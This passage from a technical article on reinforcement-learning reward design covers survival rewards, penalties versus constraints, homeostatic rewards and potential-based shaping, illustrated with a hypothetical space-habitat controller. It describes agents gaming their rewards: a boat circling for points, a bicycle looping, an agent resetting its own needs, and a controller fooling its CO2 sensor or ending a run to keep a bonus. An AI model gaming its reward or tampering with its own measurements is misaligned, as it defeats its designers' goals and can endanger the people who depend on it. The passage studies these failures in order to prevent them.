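| Reward | Crossing a circle | Narrow gap | Waiting for a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy charge, no pay for progress | 460 | 460 | 463 |
| Energy charge | 75 | 106 | 85 |
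| Penalty for walking too fast | 59 | 130 | 120 |
| Penalty for any departure from the best speed | 60 | 277 | 126 |
| Penalty for walking too fast, then energy charge | 58 | 95 | 111 |

With an energy penalty and no reward for progress, the pedestrians learned to stand still, despite a bonus for arriving. As with the walking robots, clumsy early attempts lowered the return, and discounting reduced the later losses from not arriving. By the basic formula, standing still for 20 seconds uses only about 45 joules per kilogram, less than any of the trained crowds scored. Most of the 460 is therefore the penalty for not arriving, and standing still would have ranked first on energy alone.

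Penalties for departing from the best speed, used as a stand-in for energy, worked almost as well as the best reward when people crossed an open circle, where nobody had to stop. They worked much worse at a narrow gap, where an efficient walker slows down and waits but a walker penalized for any departure from the best speed keeps moving and takes a longer path.

Even the choice of energy formula affected behaviour. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues included the energy used to speed up and slow down, average acceleration in the circle fell by half. Energy use measured with the basic formula stayed about the same, so that formula alone would not have shown the difference.

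### Survival rewards that no preference can lower

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the environment returns a separate reward for each objective, and a user sets the weights, often called preferences, to choose the balance. The survival reward usually doesn't get a weight of its own. In a widely used set of robot tasks, according to *FairDICE* (2025), every task but one adds a survival reward of 1 to its objectives, and users choose weights that sum to one. *AETDICE* (2026) confirms that in the two-objective versions, both objectives contain it. If o₁ and o₂ are the objectives without the survival reward c, and the weights are ω₁ and ω₂, the combined reward is

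ω₁(o₁ + c) + ω₂(o₂ + c) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + c

The survival reward counts in full whatever the weights are, so a user can trade speed against energy but cannot ask for a robot that takes more risks to go faster. If the habitat's designers built its reward this way, the crew could shift the balance between power and water but could not make the controller more cautious about both.

Some reward formulas make survival more valuable as the user puts more weight on efficiency. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) includes a task for a robot with six motors in which the speed objective is v + 1 and the energy objective is 3 − (sum of squared commands) + 1. With weight ω on energy and 1 − ω on speed, the constant part of the combined reward is 1 + 3ω, which rises from 1 for a user who cares only about speed to 4 for one who cares only about energy. If the robot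 can end an episode by falling, the extra 3 acts as a survival reward too. Asking for lower energy use then also makes standing still more attractive compared with learning to walk.

Designers have a good reason to put a constant in every objective. An energy objective equal to minus the sum of squared commands is never positive, so without a constant, putting all the weight on energy would train a robot to fall over at once. The code behind one recent benchmark implements this practice in Dynamic Mobility's module *moplayground.envs.generic.mobase*, which adds any "shared" objective to every component of the reward.

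If each objective includes the survival reward, weights that don't sum to one change the size of that reward, even if no one intended it. The weights on the MO-Humanoid page, 1.25 and 0.1, sum to 1.35, so a survival reward of 5 in both objectives would become 6.75.

Sharing the survival reward across objectives also inflates hypervolume, which researchers often use to score a set of policies. For two objectives, hypervolume is the area between the front and a fixed reference point. If both objectives give a reward of 1 per step for survival and the reference point is zero, a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps achieves a hypervolume of 1,000 × 1,000, or one million.

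The alternative is to make survival an objective with its own weight, as *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* does for the humanoid. The paper cuts the survival weight from 5 to 2 because the original value overwhelmed the other objectives, and checks that a standard algorithm still learns the original task as before. Users can then choose how much survival counts, but they can also set its weight so low that the agent scores higher by ending the episode.

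### Learning a set of policies and choosing afterwards

Engineers who are unsure how to set the weights in advance can train policies for many different weightings and choose among the results. Hu and Luo give two reasons to do this. The first is that requirements change, and a policy trained for one set of weights then needs retraining. The second is that people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences but can compare results they can see. Habitat engineers might not know whether a litre of water is worth 2 kilowatt-hours or 5, but they could easily choose between a policy that saves a tenth of the water and one that saves a third but uses slightly more power.

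Choosing a controller afterwards also lets engineers apply a test that they could not build into training. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) evolved controllers that add chlorine at five points in a simulated city water network. They optimised four objectives: using little chlorine, staying within safe concentrations, spreading chlorine evenly and avoiding sudden changes in dose. Chlorination is meant to prevent infection, but infection risk depended on random contamination events, so they left it out of the search and measured it in the final evaluation. The search produced a wide range of undominated controllers and outperformed PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

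The main drawback of training a separate policy for each combination of weights is the amount of computation. With weights in steps of 0.1, it takes 11 policies for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Hu and Luo reduce this by training eight policies at a time, mostly in directions that improve every objective together, and keeping every undominated policy found along the way. Because they select policies by dominance rather than weighted score, they can keep a compromise like (4, 4) if training happens to find it. Their method produced the largest hypervolume on all seven robot tasks they tried.

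Another option, which takes less computation, is to train one policy that takes the weights as an input, so that users can change the balance while it runs. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) points out that those weights may be out of date or wrong, because people's priorities shift and they don't always update the settings. Its controller estimates the current priorities from recent rewards and costs, and relies on that estimate more when it is more certain. This improved results in simulated tasks when preferences drifted. In a habitat, such a controller could also give water a different weight from the one the crew had set.

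## Should a requirement be a weighted penalty or a constraint?

Designers may accept some exchange rate between electricity and water, but few would accept one for the crew's air. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend weighted penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements that designers refuse to give up. They argue this partly on grounds of accountability, because anyone can check a controller against a stated limit, and loosening that limit visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much, but it looks like routine tuning.

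### Three formulations

Let k be the resource cost of a step, as before, and let v be the violation, which is how far the air is outside its limit (0 if it is within it). With a **fixed penalty**, each unit of violation costs the same weight w throughout training:

minimise E[Σ (kₜ + w × vₜ)]

The **Lagrangian method** uses a weight λ that changes during training. Designers choose d, the average violation they will tolerate, and the algorithm looks for a solution to

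minimise over policies, maximise over λ ≥ 0: E[Σ (kₜ + λ × (vₜ − d))]

In practice it trains the policy for a while with the current λ, measures the average violation v̄ and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (v̄ − d))

The weight rises when the average violation is above d and falls when it is below d. The step size η determines how fast the weight changes.

A **limit on each action** needs no weight:

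minimise kₜ over the actions whose predicted next state meets the requirement

A constraint requires a model that predicts the next hour's air from the power supplied to the air plant, because the requirement applies to the air but the controller chooses the power.

A step size is easier to choose than a penalty weight because it affects how quickly λ adapts, not which problem the algorithm solves. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried the same 20 numbers as penalty weights and as step sizes. None of the penalty weights achieved the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The Lagrangian classifier was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. A finer search might well have found a suitable weight, but each trial takes a full training run.

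The changing weight can also make training unstable. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that λ tends to overshoot and oscillate, so the agent breaks the limit during training. The update adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising until the violation falls to d, and by then λ may be far too high. They reduce the oscillation by making λ also respond to the current violation and its rate of change. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty can also stay at zero until the average goes over the limit, so it reacts only after a violation and can lag behind changes in the policy.

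### The shadow price

The shadow price of a requirement is the rate at which cost rises as the requirement gets stricter. For example, NASA's *6.0 Natural and Induced Environments* (2025) limits carbon dioxide to an average of 3 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) over any hour. Suppose the habitat's hourly cost of holding the level at p mmHg is 0.9/p, a formula invented for illustration. At 3 mmHg the cost is 0.30 an hour, and lowering the level slightly raises it at a rate of 0.9/3² = 0.1 per mmHg, which is the shadow price.

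The limit could instead be replaced with a penalty of w for each mmHg above 3. Letting the level rise slightly above 3 then saves 0.1 per mmHg but adds a penalty of w per mmHg. If w is 0.2, 2 or 200, the penalty exceeds the saving, so the best level is exactly 3 mmHg, as it would be with a constraint. If w is 0.05, the best level is 4.2 mmHg, where the saving from a further rise has fallen to 0.05 per mmHg.

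A penalty with a weight above the shadow price matches the constraint only if it is proportional to the violation. With a squared penalty, a tiny violation barely reduces the reward, so the best policy always includes one. In the example, a weight of 0.2 on the squared excess gives a level of about 3.2 mmHg. The quadratic oxygen penalty that Rines tested has the same property.

The penalty must also apply only to the violation. The weighted sums in the previous section reward every unit saved, including units nobody needs, and no weights give the highest score to the compromise that saves 4 units each of energy and water. Suppose instead that each unit of energy saved scores 1 and the only penalty is w for each unit by which water savings fall short of 3. Saving only energy then scores 10 − 3w, saving only water scores 0 and the compromise scores 4, so the compromise scores highest once w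 exceeds 2. Ramirez and colleagues criticize weighted sums of whole quantities but exempt penalties on the violation alone.

### Penalty and constraint in model-based building control

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues compared a weighted penalty with a constraint for heating and cooling control in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (November 2026). They used a simulator from a public competition, the Smart Buildings Challenge, in which one controller has to run buildings it has not seen before. The controller sets airflow, heating and air temperatures every five minutes. The competition's score is a weighted sum of comfort loss (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2). Comfort loss measures how far occupied rooms are outside their comfort range.

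The first controllers used model predictive control, which uses a model to predict the result of each possible action and chooses the best one. One version had to keep every predicted temperature within range. The others used the same model and solver but could let temperatures leave the range at a penalty of w. The table gives totals per 1,000 steps, and lower is better. The first three columns of figures come from 30 training scenarios (six buildings in five climates) and the last from 48 new buildings.

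| Controller | Score | Comfort part | Energy and carbon part | Score in new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 8.50 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, w = 100,000 | 8.50 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, w = 10,000 | 8.48 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 11.49 |
| Penalty, w = 3,000 | 9.14 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 52.97 |
| Penalty, w = 1,000 | 142.2 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 630.9 |

As the theory predicts, high weights gave almost the same results as the constraint, and lower ones gave up comfort to save energy.

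The controllers' weight w is in different units from the 0.6 in the score, which they never observe. To compare the 0.6 with the shadow price, Chen and colleagues calculated how much each unit of lost comfort saved. When w falls from 10,000 to 3,000, the comfort part of the score rises by 0.88, or 1.47 units of comfort loss before the 0.6 weighting. Energy and carbon fall by 0.22. Each unit of lost comfort therefore saves 0.22/1.47, or about 0.15. The score's weight of 0.6 is about four times this shadow price, so giving up comfort makes the score worse.

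The shadow price falls as the requirement is relaxed. By the same calculation, lowering w from 3,000 to 1,000 saves only about 0.015 per unit of comfort lost, a tenth as much.

A penalty scores better than the constraint when the weight on comfort in the score is below the shadow price. Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with smaller comfort weights. At a weight of 0.2, the constraint was still as good as the best penalty. At 0.06 a penalty was 1.8 per cent better, and at 0.006 it was 28 per cent better. The penalty controller that was 28 per cent better causes more than 800 times as much comfort loss as the constraint, so it is an improvement only for an owner who values comfort that little.

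The best penalty weight for the training scenarios did not suit the new buildings. At w = 10,000 the penalty did 0.2 per cent better than the constraint in training but 3.9 per cent worse on average in the 48 new buildings, because the shadow price varies with the building and climate. The penalty was more than 1 per cent worse in only six buildings, but it was 11.6 per cent worse in Phoenix. A weight that is only slightly too low in training can do much worse in new buildings. At w = 3,000 the penalty was 7.5 per cent worse than the constraint in training and 379 per cent worse in the new buildings. Engineers can avoid this by setting the weight far above any likely shadow price, but the penalty then works as a constraint.

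These controllers ran in a single simulator and looked only one step ahead, with fixed rules for slower effects such as warming a building before people arrive. The constraint applied to predicted temperatures, so model errors could still leave a room too hot or too cold.

### The same choice when a policy has to learn

Chen and colleagues then trained three groups of policies with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The first group learned from the competition's score, which penalizes discomfort with a fixed weight. The second used a Lagrangian method, which multiplied the comfort part of the score by a weight, λ, that started at 1 and rose whenever comfort loss exceeded 0.3 per 1,000 steps. In the third, a projection replaced each action with the nearest action that a thermal model predicted would keep the room within range.

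The researchers tested the policies on four combinations of building and climate left out of training. The table again gives totals per 1,000 steps, so a loss of 47 is 0.047 per step.

| Training method | Loss at 50,000 steps | 400,000 | 1.2 million | 3 million | Comfort part at 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 92 | 50 | 49 | 47 | 21 |
| Lagrangian | 93 | 47 | 38 | 28 | 1.6 |
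| Projection | 61 | 44 | 40 | 57 | 0.13 |

The projection kept rooms comfortable from the start, so its policies could learn to save energy early in training. About half of the other groups' early improvement came from learning to keep rooms comfortable. The Lagrangian policies had caught up by 1.2 million steps and kept improving, while the projected policies began to get worse at about 1.3 million.

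The fixed penalty weighted discomfort at four times its shadow price, so it did not fail by undervaluing comfort. At 3 million steps, the loss without the comfort part is about 26 for both the fixed penalty and the Lagrangian method, so the Lagrangian policies provided much better comfort for almost the same energy and carbon. Chen and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was too weak. All rooms shared a single reward, which diluted the effect of a violation in any one room, and the Lagrangian method's rising λ amplified that effect. If so, a fixed weight 20 or 30 times higher might have worked as well, but they did not try one.

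*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compared several fixed weights with a learned one. Small fixed weights left frequent violations, and the learned weight produced the fewest.

The Lagrangian policies had the lowest loss, but their comfort loss in the test buildings was still about five times the limit of 0.3. Only the projected policies were below the limit. Anyone who treats comfort as a requirement would therefore rank the methods differently from the competition's score, which lets energy savings offset discomfort.

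In the two Lagrangian runs, the weight λ had reached 61 and 50 by the end and was still rising. Ramirez and colleagues note that a weight that keeps growing often means the requirement is impossible to meet. That seems unlikely here, because the projected policies met the same limit in the test buildings.

The decline of the projected policies came entirely from higher energy use and emissions, and Chen and colleagues could not identify the cause. The algorithm may have credited the action the policy chose, although the building received the corrected one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse this mismatch in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Many forbidden actions can lead to the same corrected action. They then earn the same reward however far outside the limits they were, so the reward does not steer the policy back towards the permitted actions. The usual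 remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. In their tests with A2C, an algorithm related to PPO, this penalty clearly improved results in two balancing tasks and slightly improved them in an energy-management task, but made them slightly worse in a navigation task. Chen and colleagues used no such penalty. However, the mismatch exists from the first step, so it does not by itself explain why the decline began so late.

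All results beyond 400,000 steps come from two runs per method. The two Lagrangian runs ended with losses of 21 and 35, while the fixed-penalty loss fluctuated between 34 and 66, so the ranges overlap slightly. The type of controller mattered more than the treatment of comfort. In the competition's hidden test buildings, both model-based controllers scored about 12 per 1,000 steps, and the best learned policy scored 35.

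### Crew air as a constraint

In the habitat, the designers can make air and drinking water for the crew constraints and leave energy and total water use as costs:

minimise E[Σ γᵗkₜ], subject in every hour to carbon dioxide of at most 3 mmHg, oxygen and pressure within their ranges, and a full water ration

The designers still have to choose how many kilowatt-hours a litre is worth, but they no longer have to decide how many litres the crew's survival is worth. The constraint also rules out the quarter ration. Bui and Huynh use the same structure, a weighted sum of objectives with a limit on the expected cost of each step. They make λ depend on current conditions, because a single value cannot adapt when the limit changes. A habitat could need this too, since clean air needs a larger λ when an air plant starts to fail.

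The permitted action that uses the least energy usually lies exactly on the limit, so a controller that minimises energy will tend to hold carbon dioxide at 3 mmHg all the time. According to NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023), the seven-day average has to stay below 2.5 mmHg to keep the risk of headaches under 1 per cent. A human operator might achieve that by keeping a margin below the limit, but the controller will not unless the designers add a separate rule. The limit is also a proxy for health. NASA used to accept between 3.8 and 7.5 mmHg, and lowered the figure after evidence from flights and research.

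A limit on the next hour alone does not protect the crew in later hours. The controller could meet it by using the last of the battery and then have no permitted action left. Markgraf and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if some policy could still meet the limits at every later time. For the habitat, this means checking that enough energy will remain to run the air plant until sunrise.

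With the Lagrangian method, the designers also have to make sure the controller cannot gain by ending the run early. They could keep the survival reward c, or count the maximum violation for every hour left in the planned mission.

### What an average limit permits

A limit on the average allows bad hours as long as good ones make up for them. If carbon dioxide must average at most 3 mmHg over a day, a controller can hold it at 2.5 for 23 hours and let it stay at 14.5 for one. Applying the limit to every hour forbids this. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that under step-wise limits a low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another.

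*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the standard constrained problem as one that limits the expected discounted total of a cost. Discounting further weakens the limit because distant violations add little to the total. At γ = 0.99, a controller can meet the limit and still leave the crew in poor conditions in the second month.

The expectation also averages over missions, so a policy that keeps carbon dioxide at 2.9 mmHg in 99 missions and at 12.9 mmHg in the hundredth averages 3 mmHg. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) criticises expected-cost limits because this averaging can leave the agent unsafe from particular starting states.

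Designers without a good model can give each state its own λ instead of a single value for the whole run. But *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this makes the oscillations worse, and that the network that sets these weights can wrongly penalise safe states near dangerous ones. The paper proposes a more stable method.

For some quantities, the right limit is on the total. If the tank has to last until the next delivery, the limit should apply to how much water the crew draws by then, regardless of when they draw it.

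### When no action meets the limit

During the Apollo 13 mission in 1970, an oxygen tank exploded and three astronauts had to live for four days in a lunar module supplied for two people for two days. The module had too few cartridges for absorbing carbon dioxide, and the level of the gas reached 14.9 mmHg. The crew lowered it to 1 mmHg by adapting cartridges from the command module with plastic bags, tape and a suit hose. A controller with a strict limit of 3 mmHg would have had no permitted actions once the level passed that limit.

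A constraint therefore needs a fallback rule for when no action can satisfy it. Chen and colleagues used two such rules. When no action could keep the predicted temperatures within range, their model-based controller minimized the violation first and cost second. Their projection left the learned policy's action unchanged, so the policy had no protection when the requirement was hardest to meet. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a live trial on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, in which the learned controller returned control to the buildings' existing software whenever it had no safe action.

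Minimising the violation of a crew-air limit can be dangerous if the controller looks only one hour ahead. The controller would use all the available power to clean the air now, even though the battery might have to last four days. The Apollo crew used as little power as they could and rationed their water. A habitat's fallback rule should minimise harm over the whole emergency, which requires deciding in advance how to compare an hour at 10 mmHg of carbon dioxide with three hours at 5 mmHg. NASA's standard sets no emergency limits for carbon dioxide and leaves them to each mission.

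A weighted penalty still ranks the actions when all of them violate the requirement, so it needs no separate fallback rule. Designers can also use a constraint in normal operation and a carefully chosen penalty in emergencies.

### Strict priorities

Designers can also rank the objectives, for example air first, then water, then energy. A strict ranking gives energy almost no influence. The controller would use any amount of energy for a tiny improvement in the air, and would save energy only when choosing between actions with exactly the same effect on air and water.

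Practical versions therefore define when an objective is good enough. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes an absolute threshold, such as arriving within 30 minutes, from slack, such as arriving at most 20 per cent later than the fastest possible time. Slack has an advantage in emergencies because some policy always satisfies it, even if none meets the threshold. But slack does not guarantee any particular air quality. If the best achievable level is 10 mmHg, a 20 per cent slack permits 12.

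Thresholds also make learning harder. The paper reports that versions of Q-learning with thresholds and priorities perform very poorly in most cases, because the values they must learn depend on what happened earlier as well as the current state. For example, a traveller who has used 25 of the 30 minutes should act differently from one at the same place who has used five.

### Rewards for staying near a set point

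Animals keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar close to a set point, a process called homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build a reward from this idea. They define the drive D as a measure of how far the body's variables h are from their set points h*:

D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

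where n and m control how steeply the drive grows. The reward for a step is the reduction in drive, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. Over a run that never ends, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is fixed, so maximising this reward minimises the discounted deviations. Without discounting, the intermediate deviations cancel, and the total reward depends only on the start and end of a run. An agent could then let the air become dangerously thin without losing any reward, provided the air recovered by the end.

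With discounting there is some protection, but it is weak. At γ = 0.99, spending an hour one unit away from the set point reduces the return by only 0.01, because the agent regains nearly all of the lost reward when it returns. In the habitat, that equals the penalty for using a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, and at γ = 0.999 it falls to the penalty for a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour. Designers who want to combine a set point with resource costs would do better to subtract D itself at every step. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) do this in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, where they minimise the discounted drive directly. Their simulated agent learned to keep two resources near set points of 1 and 2, although both changed even when it rested.

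A single set point also penalises having too much. This is right for oxygen, because too much increases the danger of fire, but it makes no sense for the water tank, where the controller could raise its reward by dumping water. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes an alternative that counts only shortfalls, so a well-fed agent has no reason to make itself hungry again.

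A target range penalises values outside its two limits and treats all values between them as equally good. This removes any benefit from stockpiling beyond the upper limit. But the range doesn't affect how the controller behaves within it, so the incentive to save energy will still push the air towards whichever limit takes less energy to maintain. The range also doesn't protect anything that has no range of its own, such as the crew's sleep, and it depends on the sensor that measures the quantity.

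In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested what happens when an agent can change the measurement. The agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It also had three needs that built up over time, and it earned a set-point reward for relieving them. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs to zero. Relief could earn at most 0.75 per episode, and in all 200 layouts checked for each task, at least one way of solving the task earned more than that in total. The best policy would therefore use the reset once or twice and still reach the goal.

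The trained agents did not find this policy. In the main task, they succeeded in 2 of 80 runs with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. A cap on the reward limited how much the agents could gain by resetting their needs, but the easy reward still disrupted learning. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, they solved the task in every run.

A habitat controller that also ran the fans could do something similar by blowing clean air across the carbon dioxide sensor. The reading would stay within range while the gas built up around a sleeping crew member. This might also happen by accident, since NASA notes that fixed sensors can miss local changes in carbon dioxide.

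## Which extra rewards help learning without changing the goal?

A reward can express a goal exactly and still be almost impossible to learn from. If a controller is rewarded only after 20 correct two-way choices in a row, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts, and every failure gets the same score. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. A textbook from the University of Queensland calls these rewards "fake" because they are meant to speed up learning rather than to measure something anyone wants. The learning algorithm counts them like any other reward, so an agent may earn more by collecting them than by finishing the task.

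### Bonuses that never run out

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. Far from the goal, a lap of a circle 30 metres across takes the bicycle 30 metres closer and then 30 metres back, so the agent earns 30 and ends where it began. Circling earns only about a third as much per metre as riding straight, but the straight ride ends at the goal. If the goal is a kilometre away, the agent earns more by circling than by riding straight once it has circled for about 3.1 kilometres, ignoring any reward for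 arriving.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent trained to score highly would also finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average the agent scored 20 per cent more than human players.

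DeepMind (2020) explains the boat race as a case in which a shaping reward changed the best policy. This fairly describes what the targets do for human players, who already want to win. But the game did not directly reward progress round the course, so the agent seems to have had no separate racing reward for the targets to distort.

An agent can also collect a bonus repeatedly while staying in one place. Course slides from Brown University (2024) warn that if designers reward a robot footballer for getting the ball, it may vibrate against the ball and never try to score. In all these cases, as with the looping imitation learners described earlier, the agent gains reward for reaching a state and loses none for leaving it.

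### Draining the tank to refill it

Suppose the habitat's engineers want the controller to keep a reserve of water, so they give it a bonus of 5 each time the recycler fills the 200-litre tank by adding at least 10 litres. The controller can also open a valve that drains the tank into the recycler.

The controller can now drain 10 litres in one hour and recycle them in the next. Draining the water reduces the reward by 2, at 0.2 per litre, and recycling it might take an extra 2 kilowatt-hours, which reduce the reward by another 0.2. With the bonus of 5, each cycle has a net gain of 2.8, which raises the average reward from 0.58 to 1.98 an hour. If the recycler recovers 98 per cent of the water, the cycling loses 2.4 litres a day, eight times the loss from the crew's own use, and gradually uses up the reserve that the bonus was meant to protect.

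A bonus below 2.2 would not cover the costs of a cycle, but engineers would have to recalculate this limit whenever they changed the price of energy or water. They could instead allow the bonus only once per episode. As *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes, a one-time bonus cannot build up but can still change which actions score best. Here the controller would drain 10 litres once, for a net gain of 2.8.

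### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace several well-known shaping failures to rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, designers give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the water tank, let the potential be 0.5 per litre. A full tank then has a potential of 100, and a tank with 190 litres has a potential of 95. At γ = 0.99, the extra rewards over two hours are:

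| Action | First hour | Second hour | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain 10 litres, then refill | 0.99 × 95 − 100 = −5.95 | 0.99 × 100 − 95 = 4.00 | −1.99 |
| Keep the tank full | 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.99 |

The totals are equal, so draining and refilling the tank only wastes water and energy. The shaping still helps a controller that starts with 190 litres, because refilling the tank gives an immediate extra reward of 4.00, compared with −0.95 for leaving it as it is.

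The same cancellation happens in any task. Written out, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last. After T steps the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks to zero as the run continues. Shaping then changes every policy's return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best.

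For the bicycle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal. Apart from the discount, riding away then loses as much reward as riding the same distance closer gains, so circling gains nothing. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives the same example for a robot arm reaching for an object.

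According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the potential-based form is also necessary when nothing further is assumed about the task, because any other added reward may then lead to a worse policy. Other bonuses may still be harmless in some tasks. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, adds that Porteus published an earlier version of the main result in 1975, and that Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

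Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁, omits the factor γ from the shaping formula. This omission is the only reason the discounted reward favours staying near the set point. With Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁, the total discounted reward over an endless run would be D₀ whatever the agent did. Potential-based shaping can therefore guide an agent towards a goal only if another reward defines that goal.

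Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows why the extra rewards can still speed up learning. It proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates equal the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is. If the guess were exactly right, the best action in every state would have a shaped value of 0 and every worse action a negative value, so the agent would not have to look further ahead.

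### The potential at the end of an episode

In an episode that ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that this term depends on the agent's actions, which can affect the state it finishes in. The usual solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

In the habitat, failing to set the potential to zero at termination could be fatal. Suppose the code still gives a full tank a potential of 100 after the crew is lost. A controller that cuts off the air and ends the run in four hours keeps 0.99⁴ × 100, or about 96, plus a few hours of ordinary reward, while running the habitat properly is worth only 58. With the potential set to zero at termination, the last step takes away the 100, even though the tank is still full.

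A time limit needs different treatment. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that trainers commonly divide experience into finite episodes, which may stop in states with any potential. When a time limit cuts an episode off, F must use the last state's real potential, just as the learning target keeps that state's value. Setting the potential to zero would penalise the controller for reaching the time limit with a full tank.

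When the terminal potential is zero, the extra rewards add the same total to every episode from a given starting state. They therefore don't help methods that compare only whole-episode totals, such as the random search Mania and colleagues used on the humanoid. The extra rewards help only algorithms that learn from individual steps.

### Why a survival reward is not neutral

A constant survival reward can also be written as potential-based shaping, but only with an unusual payment at the end. The potential that gives F = c on every ordinary step is

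Φ = −c/(1 − γ)

because γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, every running state has a potential of −100. Termination has a potential of 0, so the step that ends the episode must pay 0 − (−100) = 100 instead of the usual 1. A run that ends after one hour and a run that never ends then both collect exactly 100 in survival reward.

Ordinary survival rewards include no such lump sum. Omitting it has the same effect as the hidden termination penalty of c/(1 − γ) derived earlier, so a survival reward changes the goal whenever the agent can affect how long the episode lasts. Without discounting, the lump sum that would keep the goal unchanged depends on how many steps remain before the time limit. In a 500-step pole-balancing task with a reward of 1 per step, an agent that dropped the pole at step 200 would need to receive another 300.

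At γ = 0.99, the humanoid benchmark's survival reward of 5 would leave the goal unchanged only if the robot also received a reward of 500 for falling over. A potential based on posture, such as torso height, would be more useful. The robot would lose reward as soon as it began to fall and regain it as it recovered, and the designers' trade-off between speed and risk would stay the same.

In the habitat, survival is part of what the designers want, so they have no reason to make c neutral. They should set c to reflect how much survival is worth, or replace it with a constraint, and not raise it just because that speeds up training.

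### Five rewards for surviving an epidemic

*Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (Rakhshandehroo and Coombs, 2026) tested how different rewards affect survival in ContagionRL, a simulated epidemic. One agent moves on a 50-by-50 grid among 40 people, ten of whom are infected at the start. At each step the agent chooses a movement and a level of adherence, from 0 to 1, to precautions such as wearing a mask. Full adherence cuts the infection rate by 80 per cent, and none of the rewards penalises it. The episode ends when the agent catches the disease, or after 512 steps.

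The researchers used PPO to train agents on five different rewards, with three training runs per reward, and tested every agent in 100 episodes. They compared all the agents by the number of steps before infection, regardless of which reward they were trained on.

| Reward | Amount per step while uninfected | Average adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1.00 |
| Low risk | (1 − p)², where p is the chance of infection | 1.00 |
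| Low risk plus constant | 0.8 × (1 − p)² + 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Distance | Distance to the nearest susceptible or infected person, up to 1 | 0.87 |
| Potential field | 0.1 + 0.2 × adherence + 0.7 × movement score | 1.00 |

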